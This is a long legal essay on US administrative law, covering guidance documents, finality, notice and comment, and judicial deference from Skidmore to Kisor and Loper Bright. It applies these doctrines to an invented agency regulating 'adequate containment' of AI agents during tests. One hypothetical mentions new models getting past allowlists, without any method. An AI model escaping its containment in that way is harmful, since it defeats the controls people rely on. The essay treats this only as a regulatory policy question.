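The August cases concern flavoured e-cigarettes. To sell one, a manufacturer must persuade the FDA that the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA came to require evidence that a fruit or candy flavour does more than a tobacco flavour to help adult smokers switch or cut down. It denied applications covering more than a million products and never put the requirement through notice and comment.

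Writing for the Ninth Circuit, Judge Huie (2026) upheld an FDA denial in *Drip More LLC v. FDA* on 10 August. He reasoned that agencies may usually develop standards case by case and that the tobacco statute itself calls for comparisons between products. The denial affected only Drip More, whereas a rule affects broad classes of people. On 19 August, three Fifth Circuit judges vacated another denial in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026). They found that FDA leaders had settled the policy in internal memos, that reviewers applied it like a checklist, and that it governed an unlimited number of future applicants.

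The judges drew different conclusions from much the same fact. Drip More's lawyer told the Ninth Circuit that ten applications had included the comparative evidence and that the FDA had approved all ten. Huie thought this helped to show that the requirement was not a disguised ban. The Fifth Circuit noted that the successful applicants had supplied the evidence, and concluded that the requirement determined who won approval. Both conclusions can be right, since a standard that some firms can meet may still bind all of them. But the Fifth Circuit also called the requirement a de facto ban, which is hard to reconcile with ten approvals out of ten.

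Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) expected the FDA to appeal. In 2025, the Supreme Court had declined to decide whether the FDA needed notice-and-comment rulemaking. Unless the Court decides that question, an agency that applies an unwritten or informal standard to everyone will fare differently depending on where the challenger sues.

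### Whether a court can hear the case yet

Both e-cigarette makers had a denial to challenge. A firm that wants to challenge guidance before the agency applies it must show that the guidance is "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished its decision-making, and its action must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. In that case, ranchers and irrigation districts challenged a wildlife agency's opinion recommending minimum water levels to protect endangered fish. The opinion was formally only advice to the agency that ran the reservoirs, but that agency would have lost its legal protection if it had ignored the advice and harmed the fish. The Supreme Court therefore held that the opinion was final.

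Two later cases made it easier to sue before an agency starts enforcement. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the EPA had ordered an Idaho couple to restore a building plot they had filled with earth and rock, or face fines of up to $75,000 a day. The Court let them sue at once, because they could not make the agency start enforcement proceedings and their potential liability grew daily. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), a company that wanted to mine peat challenged a determination that its land contained federally protected waters. A favourable determination would have shielded the owner from government enforcement for five years, so the Court held that an unfavourable one had legal consequences too. Both cases concerned decisions about a particular piece of land, and general guidance seldom has such definite effects.

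Living guidance can meet the first half of the *Bennett* test even though it is updated often. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* (2026), the mere possibility that an agency will later revise a decision does not stop it from being final. "Ver 1.0" on the cover would not by itself keep a document out of court. The harder question is nearly always whether the guidance has legal consequences, and the D.C. Circuit has ruled both ways on that.

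*Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000) concerned EPA guidance on when state officials should demand more monitoring in air-pollution permits. The guidance ended with a disclaimer that it was not final action and created no rights. The court reasoned that a document is binding for practical purposes if an agency treats it as controlling in the field and leads companies and states to believe that permits will fail unless they follow it. Despite the disclaimer, the court held that the guidance was final, and set it aside because the EPA had issued it without notice and comment.

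*National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014) concerned limits the EPA had recommended on dissolved salts in streams below Appalachian coal mines, for officials to consider when issuing permits. Then-Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that actual legal effect matters most in deciding whether guidance is a rule. State officials and mining companies could ignore the recommendations without legal penalty, and the EPA could not use them to justify refusing a permit. The court therefore had no final action to review, although the EPA had titled the document "Final Guidance". A company could still sue if it was refused a permit.

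The wording of the guidance explains the two different outcomes better than its effect on firms does. The air-permit guidance was full of commands, while the mining guidance was full of recommendations and caveats, but a mining company that needed a permit might have felt just as much pressure as a power company did. Some judges have since returned to practical effect. The Congressional Research Service describes one opinion holding that an interpretive rule can be final if the agency treats it as binding, even though the rule lacks the force of law by itself. Purely scientific advice still doesn't count as final action. Judge Freeman (2024), writing for the Third Circuit, dismissed a challenge to the EPA's 2022 health advisory on a chemical in drinking water, brought by its manufacturer Chemours, for that reason.

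### The review dilemma

A court will therefore dismiss a challenge if the guidance has no legal consequences. If the guidance binds firms, the court can hear the case but will set the guidance aside because the agency skipped notice and comment. Either way, the judge does not consider whether the advice was good. In a 2009 case about an instruction letter to mine inspectors, Judge Birch of the Eleventh Circuit concluded that the court had no jurisdiction because the letter was a policy statement.

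The dilemma weakens the fourth premise, on accountability, because it keeps courts from judging the merits of guidance that is binding in practice but has no legal force.

Some judges and scholars reply that review at the enforcement stage is enough, because an agency that acts on its guidance must then defend the policy from scratch, on a factual record. MacKinnon dismissed the gas case partly because he lacked a proper record, including the contracts that the generators feared losing. Later review can work for a firm that is willing to litigate. But Parrillo's interviews suggest that many firms will comply or settle long before a case reaches a judge, and those that do go to court wait a long time. Drip More applied in September 2020, received its denial in October 2021 and lost in August 2026. Caruso (2026), in *How agencies make law without making law*, describes an Alaskan pipe company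 that spent years contesting guidance under which the Army Corps of Engineers treated permafrost as protected water. The company lost at every level. This is an advocate's account, since Caruso writes for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which took the company's case to the Supreme Court, but the delay it describes is fairly typical.

Enforcement-stage review does even less for the people whom the guidance should protect, because they are not the ones facing enforcement. The plaintiffs in the corn case won on procedure but lost their challenge to the FDA letting producers blend contaminated corn with clean corn. The court held that it could not review the agency's choice not to prosecute.

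A more radical proposal is to judge a document only by the procedure behind it. The law professor Jacob Gersen argued for a version of this in 2007. A document could bind only if the agency used notice and comment. Otherwise it would stay valid as guidance, but the agency could never rely on it as law. Courts would no longer have to guess at practical effects. Starr's dissent comes close to this view. He saw the risk that agencies would relabel their regulations as guidance, but thought it "more theoretical than real", since Congress often orders agencies to make regulations. Congress has given NIST no such order for frontier AI. The proposal would also remove the one threat that now deters an agency from bullying firms with informal documents, that a court may strike them down. David Franklin, another law professor, objected in 2010 that the public would lose its chance to comment in advance,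 and that those who benefit from regulation would often get no later chance in court.

It seems better to decide separately whether guidance is reviewable and whether it is an unlawful rule, as some recent finality decisions do. A court could then review guidance that has serious enough consequences, and leave it standing if the agency's reasons were sound. Firms would get a hearing on the merits, and the agency could still act quickly. The guidance would still need some legal consequence, so courts could not review technical advice with no statute behind it.

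Agencies can also act fast by issuing an interim final rule. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026), such a rule takes effect immediately, without prior comment, and courts can review it. But the agency needs the power to make rules and a recognised reason, usually good cause, for skipping prior comment.

Congress can act on guidance even when courts cannot. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must submit new rules to Congress, which can cancel them by a joint resolution that the president signs. The Government Accountability Office has concluded that the Act covers some nonbinding guidance. Caruso wants Congress to use this power more. But the power is poorly suited to frequently updated guidance, because a resolution cancels the whole document and bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar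 one.

### The October practices in court

Tarn, the invented developer, thinks allowlists are unworkable for long tests. If it sued over recommendation 1.5 as the agencies wrote it, the court would probably dismiss the case at the first hearing, because the practices are voluntary and the agencies have no proceeding in which they could apply them to Tarn. The Chemours advisory is the nearest precedent. A suit by Osier, the payroll company, claiming that the recommendation is too weak would do no better.

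Changing "should" to "must" would not by itself give Tarn anything to challenge, because an order from an agency with no power to enforce it has no legal consequences. Suppose, then, that Congress has also let an agency halt any agent test that is not "reasonably secure", and that the agency acts against every developer that tests without a monitored gateway.

If the agency proves only that Tarn had no gateway, and refuses to hear argument about whether Tarn needed one, it is using the practice as a legislative rule under MacKinnon's test. The case is harder if the agency proves each time that the test was insecure but has never accepted an alternative to the gateway. Starr would call the practice guidance. The majority in the corn case probably would not, given the word "must" and the uniform enforcement. The Fifth Circuit would also point to the uniformity, while the Ninth might see a series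 of individual decisions under a statute that allows them.

The agency could also argue that it was only interpreting "reasonably secure". That argument might work for a gateway requirement, but it would be harder to make for an exact figure, such as a rule that staff must be able to cut an agent off within 60 seconds. In *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), the Seventh Circuit rejected an informal requirement that keepers of dangerous animals build fences eight feet high. The underlying regulation required only enclosures strong enough to contain the animals, and nobody could derive eight feet from that by interpretation.

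Whether exceptions help the agency would depend on how it offers them. In the gas case, the Commission's willingness to hear objections to the policy itself helped its position. In the corn case, the FDA's exemptions counted against it because they implied that everyone without one was breaking the law. The agency would do best to let Tarn argue that a gateway is unnecessary, rather than make it apply for permission to do without one.

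Tarn would not have to wait for an order halting its tests before challenging the document in court. Under the reasoning in *Appalachian Power*, the document would probably be final if the agency had a pattern of acting against every departure from it. A court that found it to be a legislative rule would then normally vacate it, even if the agency had held workshops with developers. In a case about screening airport workers, the Transportation Security Administration had taken comments only from airport operators, and Chief Judge Srinivasan (2025) held for the D.C. Circuit that it should have heard the general public. Osier would therefore be entitled to comment too. The Yale Journal on Regulation reports that, because of the security risks, the court delayed the effect of its judgment until the agency had made a new rule or decided that it needed none.

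An agency that lost to Tarn might get similar time to start again with notice and comment. The gateway requirement could then bind every developer, but the agency would lose the speed that made guidance attractive. Under the reasoning in *Perez*, it would also need notice and comment for each later amendment.

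## How much weight courts give an agency's own reading

Guidance that survives a challenge under section 553 may still be wrong about the law. When a case depends on what a legal text means, a judge can interpret it independently or defer to the agency, accepting its reading even if the judge would have preferred another. The more readily judges defer, the closer guidance comes to being binding law, because a firm with the better argument can still lose.

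American courts treat an agency's reading of a statute, which Congress wrote, differently from its reading of a regulation, which the agency wrote. If Congress required developers to test agents in a "secure" environment, for example, an agency could issue guidance on the statute, or it could make a regulation that spelled out the duty and then issue guidance on the regulation. For about two decades, guidance on a regulation carried far more weight in court than guidance on a statute.

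The October 2026 practices don't interpret either kind of text, so a court would have no reading to defer to. Deference will matter to frontier developers once there is a binding text for guidance to interpret.

### Readings of a statute

The oldest doctrine, from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), now governs most guidance on statutes. Employees of a packing plant wanted overtime pay for nights they had spent on or near the premises in case of a fire alarm. The statute did not settle whether waiting counted as work, but the federal official who administered it had published his views in a bulletin. The Supreme Court held that his views did not bind judges but deserved weight according to how thoroughly he had considered the question, how sound his reasoning was, and how consistent he had been. Justice Jackson called this the "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". Schwinn, in *Kisor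 and the Piecemeal Dismantling of the Modern Administrative State*, describes the doctrine as a sliding scale.

From 1984, courts gave more weight to agencies' readings of statutes under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The case concerned the EPA's decision to treat a whole factory as one source of air pollution, which let the owner install new equipment without the strictest review if emissions fell elsewhere on the site. The Court told judges to apply Congress's answer if the statute gave one directly, and to accept any reasonable answer from the agency if the statute was silent or ambiguous. The EPA had changed its definition of a source, and the Court regarded this as a normal part of running a programme.

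Two later decisions excluded most guidance from Chevron deference. In *Christensen v. Harris County* (2000), the Court gave only Skidmore weight to a Labor Department letter saying that a Texas county could not force its deputy sheriffs to use up their compensatory time off. It said the same went for policy statements, agency manuals and enforcement guidelines. *United States v. Mead* (2001) concerned a customs letter that classified day planners as diaries, which made them subject to a tariff. The Court held that Chevron applied only where Congress had given an agency power to make rules with the force of law and the agency had used that power. Forty-six customs offices were issuing more than 10,000 such letters a year, and the Court did not think anyone could seriously call that lawmaking.

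Where Chevron applied, an agency could generally change its reading of a statute without losing deference. In *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X* (2005), the Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's decision to regulate cable internet lightly, although an appeals court had already read the statute the other way. An agency could replace a court's earlier reading with its own unless the court had found the statute unambiguous. The commission later reversed its classification of broadband three more times, in 2015, 2017 and 2024.

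### What remains after *Loper Bright*

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishermen challenged a regulation that made them pay for observers aboard their boats. Six justices voted to overrule *Chevron*, under which courts had deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Chief Justice Roberts relied on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, under which the reviewing court decides all relevant questions of law. He reasoned that even an ambiguous statute has a best meaning, which judges have to find. In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit decided for itself how the Communications Act classified broadband and rejected the Federal Communications Commission's latest interpretation.

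Agencies kept some influence over what statutes mean. Congress can still delegate a choice to an agency by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides how far the delegation extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it. Courts also still defer to agencies on facts, and they can still give an agency's reading of a statute weight under Skidmore. Roberts thought such a reading especially useful if officials had adopted it at about the time of the statute and had kept to it since. Frequently updated guidance will seldom meet both conditions.

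May and Myers (2026), in *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement*, call *Loper Bright* foundational to the future shape of the field. The decision changed less for guidance than that suggests, because *Mead* had already left most guidance with *Skidmore* weight, but legislative rules lost more weight. An agency that only wants to say what a statute means now has less reason to go through notice and comment, because a judge will decide the meaning either way. Notice and comment is still worthwhile where Congress has delegated a choice to the agency, because a regulation made under that power binds firms.

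Agencies also can't count on old statutes to give them large new powers. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), which May and Myers reprint, the Supreme Court held that a power to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not include imposing tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for an extraordinary power, though only parts of his opinion had a majority. An agency that claimed a power to halt AI training under a 1970s statute would face the same objection, even if its guidance was persuasive on other points.

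*Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024) gave firms more time to sue agencies. A North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 regulation on debit-card fees. The usual six-year limit had run out before the truck stop opened, but the Court held that the six years begin when the agency's action injures the particular plaintiff. A developer founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a containment regulation from 2027, and a judge would read the statute without deferring to the agency. The change matters less for living guidance, because the agency would have replaced the 2027 version many times by then. However, each new version would still depend on the 2027 regulation.

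### Readings of a regulation

During the Second World War, the Office of Price Administration froze prices at the highest each seller had charged in March 1942. The Seminole Rock & Sand Company argued that a price counted only if the company had both charged it and delivered the stone that month. The agency counted anything delivered in March, whenever the seller had charged for it. In *Bowles v. Seminole Rock & Sand Co.* (1945), the Supreme Court agreed with the agency and said its reading had "controlling weight unless it is plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation." As Schwinn points out, the justices also analysed the text themselves and reached the same result, so it isn't clear how much the deference mattered.

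The agency's own reading clearly mattered in *Auer v. Robbins* (1997). Police sergeants and lieutenants in St. Louis claimed overtime. Under a Labor Department regulation, employees on a fixed salary could not claim it, but an employee whose pay was "subject to" certain deductions did not count as salaried. The police manual allowed such deductions as a punishment, and the police department had docked one sergeant's pay. The Supreme Court asked the Secretary of Labor for his view. He answered in a brief, apparently for the first time, that a theoretical risk of deductions did not take away an employee's salaried status. Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, accepted this in one short paragraph.

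Oddly, after *Christensen* and *Mead*, a Labor Department letter normally controlled the case if it interpreted the department's own ambiguous regulation, but had only the power to persuade if it interpreted an ambiguous statute.

Scalia came to regret the *Auer* doctrine, arguing that it rewards agencies for writing vague regulations, since officials can decide later, without notice and comment, what those regulations require. Daniel Walters, a law professor, tested this prediction on federal rules from 1982 to 2016. According to Hammond and Walker (2025), in *Stare Decisis and the Missing Administrability Inquiry*, he found that agencies had not made their rules measurably vaguer in response to *Auer*.

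Scalia's other objection applies regardless of anyone's motives. The exemption for interpretive rules assumes that they don't bind the public, but, he wrote in 2015, "Interpretive rules that command deference do have the force of law." In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), Justice Elena Kagan answered that the agency still has to show that someone broke the regulation, and that a court has the last word on what the regulation means. That is formally correct, but if the court accepts any reasonable reading the agency offers, a firm that wants to stay out of trouble has to obey the guidance.

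The Supreme Court had begun to limit *Auer* before then. *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012) concerned drug company representatives who visit doctors to promote medicines. The industry had long treated them as outside salesmen, who do not get overtime, and the Labor Department had never objected. The department then argued in court briefs that they were not outside salesmen, and changed its reasoning when the case reached the Supreme Court. The majority refused to defer because the new reading would have made companies liable for years of conduct that nobody had told them was unlawful. It called this "unfair surprise." The majority also found the department's reasoning unpersuasive, so it gave the reading no weight under *Skidmore* either.

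### Kisor's five conditions

James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder in 1982, and the veterans' agency refused. It reopened and granted his claim in 2006, but paid him only from that year. Its regulation allowed benefits from the earlier date if newly found service records were "relevant", but the agency read that word to exclude records that didn't bear on its reason for the first refusal. The Federal Circuit thought both sides' readings reasonable and deferred to the agency.

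The Supreme Court sent the case back. Kagan's opinion kept *Auer* but allowed deference only if the agency's reading meets five conditions:

1. The regulation is genuinely ambiguous, even after the judge has used every ordinary tool of interpretation, including its text, structure, history and purpose.
2. The reading is reasonable, so it falls within the range of meanings that the ambiguity leaves open.
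3. The reading is the agency's authoritative or official position, and not the view of some official acting alone.
4. The reading draws on the agency's substantive expertise.
5. The reading reflects fair and considered judgment. An argument invented for a lawsuit does not qualify, and neither does a new reading that causes unfair surprise.

Under the last condition, Kagan noted that the Court had only rarely deferred to a reading that conflicted with an earlier one.

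The justices disagreed about how much of *Auer* survived. SCOTUSblog's *Kisor v. Wilkie* reports that Roberts, who cast the deciding vote, joined Kagan's account of the limits on deference and of the respect due to precedent, but not her defence of deference itself. Justice Gorsuch would have overruled *Auer* and given agencies only *Skidmore* weight, and he called the decision "more a stay of execution than a pardon". Justice Kavanaugh also wanted to overrule it, but predicted that judges who took the first condition seriously would almost always find a best reading and never reach the question of deference.

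The outcome of Kisor's own case supports this view. When the case returned to the Federal Circuit, the government no longer asked for deference. The court ruled against Kisor again, this time deciding that "relevant" was not genuinely ambiguous and meant what the agency said it meant.

### What lower courts did with *Kisor*

Hammond and Walker collected 991 decisions that cited *Kisor* in the five years ending the day before *Loper Bright* in June 2024. In 466 of them, a court reviewed an agency's reading of a regulation. Research assistants coded each decision for 47 variables, such as the agency, the result and the conditions the court discussed, and Hammond or Walker then checked every decision.

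Federal courts upheld the agency's reading 57.0% of the time. Nearly nine in ten decisions mentioned the first condition, that the regulation be ambiguous, and 65.8% of those decisions found the regulation unambiguous. The agency won 51.7% of the time when courts found the regulation unambiguous and 84.4% of the time when they found it ambiguous.

The difference between 51.7% and 84.4% does not isolate the effect of deference. A judge who already leans towards the agency may be more willing to call the text ambiguous, and the cases in the two groups differ in other ways. The figures show that agencies often win without deference. They also suggest that once a court has found a regulation ambiguous, it seldom uses the other four conditions to rule against the agency.

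Courts deferred in 114 of the 466 decisions, about a quarter. Since all five conditions have to be met, a court that defers ought to address all of them, but only 48 of the 114 decisions (42.1%) did so. Some of the others may have skipped a condition because the parties didn't dispute it, but this explains only part of the shortfall, since Hammond and Walker counted a condition as addressed if the court merely noted that nobody disputed it. About half a dozen decisions cited *Kisor* but still applied the old *Auer* test. Within a week of each other in 2020, the First Circuit described *Kisor* as reaffirming *Auer*, while the Eighth Circuit thought *Auer* "substantially restricted, if not all but overruled".

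Hammond and Walker also sorted the decisions by whose approach the court had followed in practice. Courts followed Kavanaugh's approach, in which the judge settles the meaning at the first condition, in 58.6% of decisions and Kagan's in 37.3%. This sorting took more judgment than the rest of the coding. Success rates also varied widely by agency, with the Labor Department winning 35.6% of its 59 cases and the immigration agencies winning 64.2% of theirs.

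The study has no baseline from before *Kisor*. Earlier researchers found that agencies won between 71% and 82% of the cases in which courts invoked *Auer*, but Hammond and Walker warn against attributing the fifteen- or twenty-point difference from their own results to *Kisor*. The earlier studies covered different courts and used different coding, and agencies and their opponents may have changed which readings they were willing to litigate as judges grew more sceptical. For the same reason, Hammond and Walker describe their view that the five conditions are unworkable as an impression rather than a measurement.

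Weaker deference probably won't make many firms stop following guidance, since few of Parrillo's interviewees thought firms obeyed it because of deference, even before *Kisor* and *Loper Bright*. But it does make agencies more accountable to a firm prepared to litigate. Courts seldom reach the merits of guidance when they review it before enforcement, but a judge who decides an enforcement case without deferring has to ask whether the agency read the law correctly.

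### Whether *Auer* will last

By early December 2026 the Supreme Court had not reconsidered *Auer*, but it had heard *Beaird v. United States*, a case about whether to keep a closely related rule. The U.S. Sentencing Commission writes guidelines that judges must consider when they sentence federal offenders, and publishes commentary explaining them. In *Stinson v. United States* (1993), the Court borrowed the *Seminole Rock* test and told judges to treat the commentary as authoritative unless it was unlawful or a plainly wrong reading of the guideline.

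Kendrick Beaird was convicted of possessing a gun as a felon. The sentencing guideline recommends a longer sentence if the gun can take a "large capacity magazine", which the commentary defines as one that holds more than 15 rounds. Beaird's magazine held 17, which his lawyer argues is an ordinary size. The commentary turns a vague phrase into an exact number, much as the animal-fence requirement in *Hoctor* did.

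The Justice Department did not defend the Fifth Circuit's position that commentary controls even when the guideline is unambiguous. Sauer, Duva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brief for the United States Supporting Vacatur* that *Stinson* survives but that judges should apply it with *Kisor*'s limits. They still expect the commentary to prevail often, because the Commission adopts it by a formal vote and usually takes public comment first. The Court appointed an outside lawyer to defend *Stinson* as it stands. A brief described on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Beaird v. United States* (2026) page asks the justices to end deference to agencies' readings of their own regulations, which goes much further than the question they agreed to hear.

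At the argument on 13 October, Justice Gorsuch worried that other agencies would demand the same treatment for their interpretive rules and asked, "What would be left of *Loper Bright*?", according to Balls & Strikes' *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts doubted that *Loper Bright* was relevant, since the Commission belongs to the judicial branch and gives non-binding advice. Justice Alito did not see how judges could define a large magazine without some deference to the Commission's policy choice. Balls & Strikes is an advocacy site hostile to the conservative justices, but Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* also reported that the Court seemed sceptical of ending deference to the commentary.

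The Supreme Court's docket for *Kendrick Jarrell Beaird, Petitioner v. United States* (2025) listed no decision as of 2 December. In *Supreme Court to Reconsider Deference to Sentencing Guidelines Commentary*, the law firm Baker Donelson expects one by June 2027.

*Auer* is vulnerable in the long run. The sentence in section 706 that Roberts relied on to overrule *Chevron* also directs courts to determine what the terms of an agency action mean, and a regulation is an agency action. But Roberts voted to keep *Auer* in 2019 out of respect for precedent, and his questions in October gave no sign that he had changed his mind. If the Court did overrule it, guidance on regulations would have *Skidmore* weight, as guidance on statutes already does.

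### "Adequate containment" in three versions

In this invented example, Congress authorises an agency to regulate tests of AI agents. After notice and comment, the agency issues a regulation that requires developers to keep agents in "adequate containment" during tests. Over the next 18 months, it publishes three versions of guidance on what the phrase means.

| Version | What counts as "adequate containment" | How the agency issued it |
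|---|---|---|
| 1 (month 1) | An allowlist | The agency's head signed it and attached a technical report |
| 2 (month 9) | An allowlist, plus a gateway that staff watch live | The head signed it and attached tests in which new models got past allowlists |
| 3 (month 18) | No network connection at all | Staff posted it on a web page of questions and answers, without reasons |

A developer that gave its agent open access to the internet would break the regulation on any reading, so the agency would not need deference to punish it. It is less obvious that the regulation requires an allowlist, since a developer might argue that close supervision contains an agent just as well. If the judge consults the dictionary, the rest of the regulation and the explanation the agency gave when it made the regulation, and still finds the phrase ambiguous, the agency has a good claim to deference. An allowlist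 is a reasonable reading of "containment", the agency's head adopted it officially, the choice called for technical knowledge, and the reading contradicts nothing the agency has said before. It would also carry considerable weight under *Skidmore*, because the agency adopted it soon after the regulation and explained it thoroughly.

**Version 2.** The new reading still meets the first four conditions, and the agency's claim to expertise is stronger because it has run tests. The fifth condition is now a problem, because the agency told developers for eight months that an allowlist was adequate and now says that an allowlist alone is not. A judge could follow Kagan's remark about conflicting readings and refuse to defer for that reason alone. A more sympathetic judge would notice that the agency had explained the change and applied it only to later tests, so it caused no unfair surprise. Skidmore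 weight is easier to keep, because consistency is only one of several factors and a judge can weigh the test results against the inconsistency. The agency would probably persuade most judges, but it would have to rely on its evidence to do so.

In month 19 Tarn, the invented developer from earlier sections, tests an agent behind an allowlist and a gateway that its staff watch live. This setup satisfied version 2 but not version 3, and the agency fines Tarn. The agency's reading in version 3 may not be reasonable, because a developer cannot test some agents without a network and the regulation presumably allows testing. The reading appears on a staff web page, which may not be the agency's official position, and nothing on the page draws on expertise. The reading also contradicts two earlier ones, both signed by the agency's head.

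Under *Skidmore*, the court would give the agency's reading almost no weight. Tarn's lawyer would point out that the agency has twice in 18 months called something less than total isolation adequate. The agency could still win if the judge independently decided that "adequate containment" meant total isolation, but the agency's own earlier documents would be the best evidence against that reading.

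Hammond and Walker cite a 2020 case with similar facts, in which the Second Circuit refused to defer to the Board of Immigration Appeals because the Board had interpreted the same regulation in conflicting ways. The court reasoned that conflicting readings could not be the Board's official position or its considered judgment. In a 2021 case, Judge Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit wrote that shifting readings always risk unfair surprise.

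If Congress had put "adequate containment" in the statute and the agency had issued guidance without first writing a regulation, *Kisor* would not apply. Courts would give versions 1 and 2 *Skidmore* weight at most, and version 3 almost none. The agency might argue that Congress left the choice to it by using a flexible word like "adequate." That argument would be stronger if the agency had made the choice in a regulation.

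The Supreme Court's decision in *Perez* allows the agency to publish all three versions without notice and comment, but each revision gives a judge another reason not to defer. If the agency wrote the gateway into the regulation, it would not need deference, though it could no longer revise the gateway as quickly as guidance.

### Revision as a sign of expertise

Officials who write living guidance can reasonably reply that the models changed between months 1 and 9. Continuing to call allowlists adequate after watching models get past them would have shown less expertise than revising the guidance. In both *Chevron* and *Brand X*, the Supreme Court accepted that an agency should reconsider its policy as circumstances change. A court that counts every revision against an agency encourages it to leave outdated advice in place, and outdated advice about containment could get people hurt.

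A judge usually can't tell whether an agency changed its reading because it learned something or because it got a new head. The FCC's reversals on broadband followed changes of administration more closely than changes in the technology. Consistency is a crude test, but judges can apply it without technical knowledge. An agency that wants credit for learning can help the judge by publishing with each version the evidence that prompted it, as this one did with version 2 but not with version 3. Courts do respond to expertise. In a 2020 case that Hammond and Walker describe, the D.C. Circuit deferred to the EPA on a technical point about renewable fuel because the answer depended on what the agency knew.

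An agency could also avoid much of the problem by separating the meaning of the regulation from the facts. Suppose the agency had said in version 1 that containment is adequate if it reliably keeps an agent out of systems that aren't part of the test, and that on present evidence an allowlist does this. In version 2, it could then have kept that meaning and reported that the evidence had changed. The agency would have one consistent reading to defend, and courts have long deferred most to an agency's scientific predictions within its field. Kavanaugh suggested something similar in *Kisor*. He thought that regulations with open-ended words such as "reasonable" or "feasible" leave the agency to choose a policy, and that a court should ask whether the choice was reasonable, not whether the agency found the right meaning.

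Version 3 would be hard to defend this way because the agency had no new evidence to report. The approach also makes enforcement slower. To fine Tarn, the agency would have to prove that a watched gateway does not reliably contain the agent Tarn was testing, and Tarn could bring its own experts to dispute that. Developers would also be less certain whether they were complying, since an allowlist that was adequate for one model might not be for the next. They might discover this before the agency had published anything.

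## What an American agency owes to firms that relied on an earlier version

Even if a court accepts the agency's view of "adequate containment", Tarn, the hypothetical developer, may still have a grievance. Tarn built its tests to satisfy version 2 of the guidance, and the agency fined it for a test Tarn ran a month after the agency published version 3. Tarn has lost some legal certainty, the ability to know in advance what the law requires.

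Firms lose some legal certainty with every revision. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that this uncertainty is worth accepting within reasonable bounds. Their example is the EU's AI Act, which states many requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards and codes. They argue that nobody can work out all of that detail in advance, so developers and regulators have to learn by trying things and disputing the results. Settling the rules too early would cut that learning short. This is a good reason to keep revising guidance, but it doesn't settle who should bear the loss when a firm has spent money on a reading that the regulator later abandons.

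Under American law, a firm that relied on an earlier version of an agency's guidance can make three kinds of claim. It can argue that it lacked fair notice because it could not have known what the agency required, or that the agency changed its position without explaining why. It can also ask the court to hold the agency to its earlier word, but this almost never succeeds.

### "I could not have known"

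An agency that issues an interpretive rule claims only to explain existing law, so a new version can imply that firms following the old one were breaking the law all along. Courts limit the harm to these firms through the fair notice doctrine, which they derive from the constitutional right to due process.

General Electric used to dismantle electrical transformers containing PCBs, which are toxic chemicals. It rinsed the transformers with solvent, distilled the dirty solvent, burned the separated PCBs, and reused the rest. The EPA read its regulation to require burning all the dirty solvent without distilling it first. An administrative judge found that distillation reduced the amount of contaminated material but still fined the company $25,000, according to OpenJurist's *General Electric Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. In 1995 the D.C. Circuit deferred to the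 EPA's reading but threw out the fine, because a company acting in good faith could not have identified the EPA's standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulation and the agency's other public statements. The text was unclear, and the EPA's own offices had disagreed about it. In an earlier PCB case, ELR's *Rollins Envtl. Servs. (NJ) v. EPA* (1991), the same court had also upheld the agency's reading but set aside the penalty.

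In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency decisions against broadcasters because they had no notice that brief swearing or nudity could break the law. To decide what they could have known, the Court looked to the Federal Communications Commission's 2001 policy statement on indecency, which treated it as important whether a programme dwelt on the offensive material. In 2004 the commission decided that a single expletive could be indecent, and it then applied this new policy to earlier broadcasts, including one from 2002 in which Cher swore once on live television. It also fined ABC and its affiliates about $1.24 million for seven seconds of nudity in a 2003 police drama. The ruling left the commission free to apply its new policy to later programmes.

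Fair notice therefore protects what a firm did before the change. An earlier version of living guidance can support a firm's complaint by showing what the firm reasonably believed, but each new version gives notice for the future. Tarn tested its agent after version 3 appeared, so it would have to argue that the staff web page did not make the agency's position clear.

### "You changed your mind without explaining"

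The FCC's policy on expletives had already reached the Supreme Court in 2009, when the Court considered whether the commission had justified changing it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Justice Scalia wrote that an agency may change its policy if it shows that it is aware of the change and gives good reasons for it. The agency need not prove that the new policy is better, but it owes a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts the factual findings behind the old one, or if people have relied heavily on the old one. The commission had openly said that it was abandoning its earlier approach, so it won. MTSU's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations (2012)* recounts that the broadcasters won the later case because the commission had not given them fair notice. An agency can therefore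 have a good reason for a new policy and still act unlawfully by applying it to earlier conduct.

In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a Labor Department regulation because the department had not said why it was upsetting decades of reliance. Since 1978 the department had treated service advisers, who sell repairs at car dealerships, as exempt from overtime pay. It said so in an opinion letter and later in a handbook for its own staff, and dealers designed commission-based pay around the exemption. The regulation, issued in 2011, reversed that position with almost no explanation.

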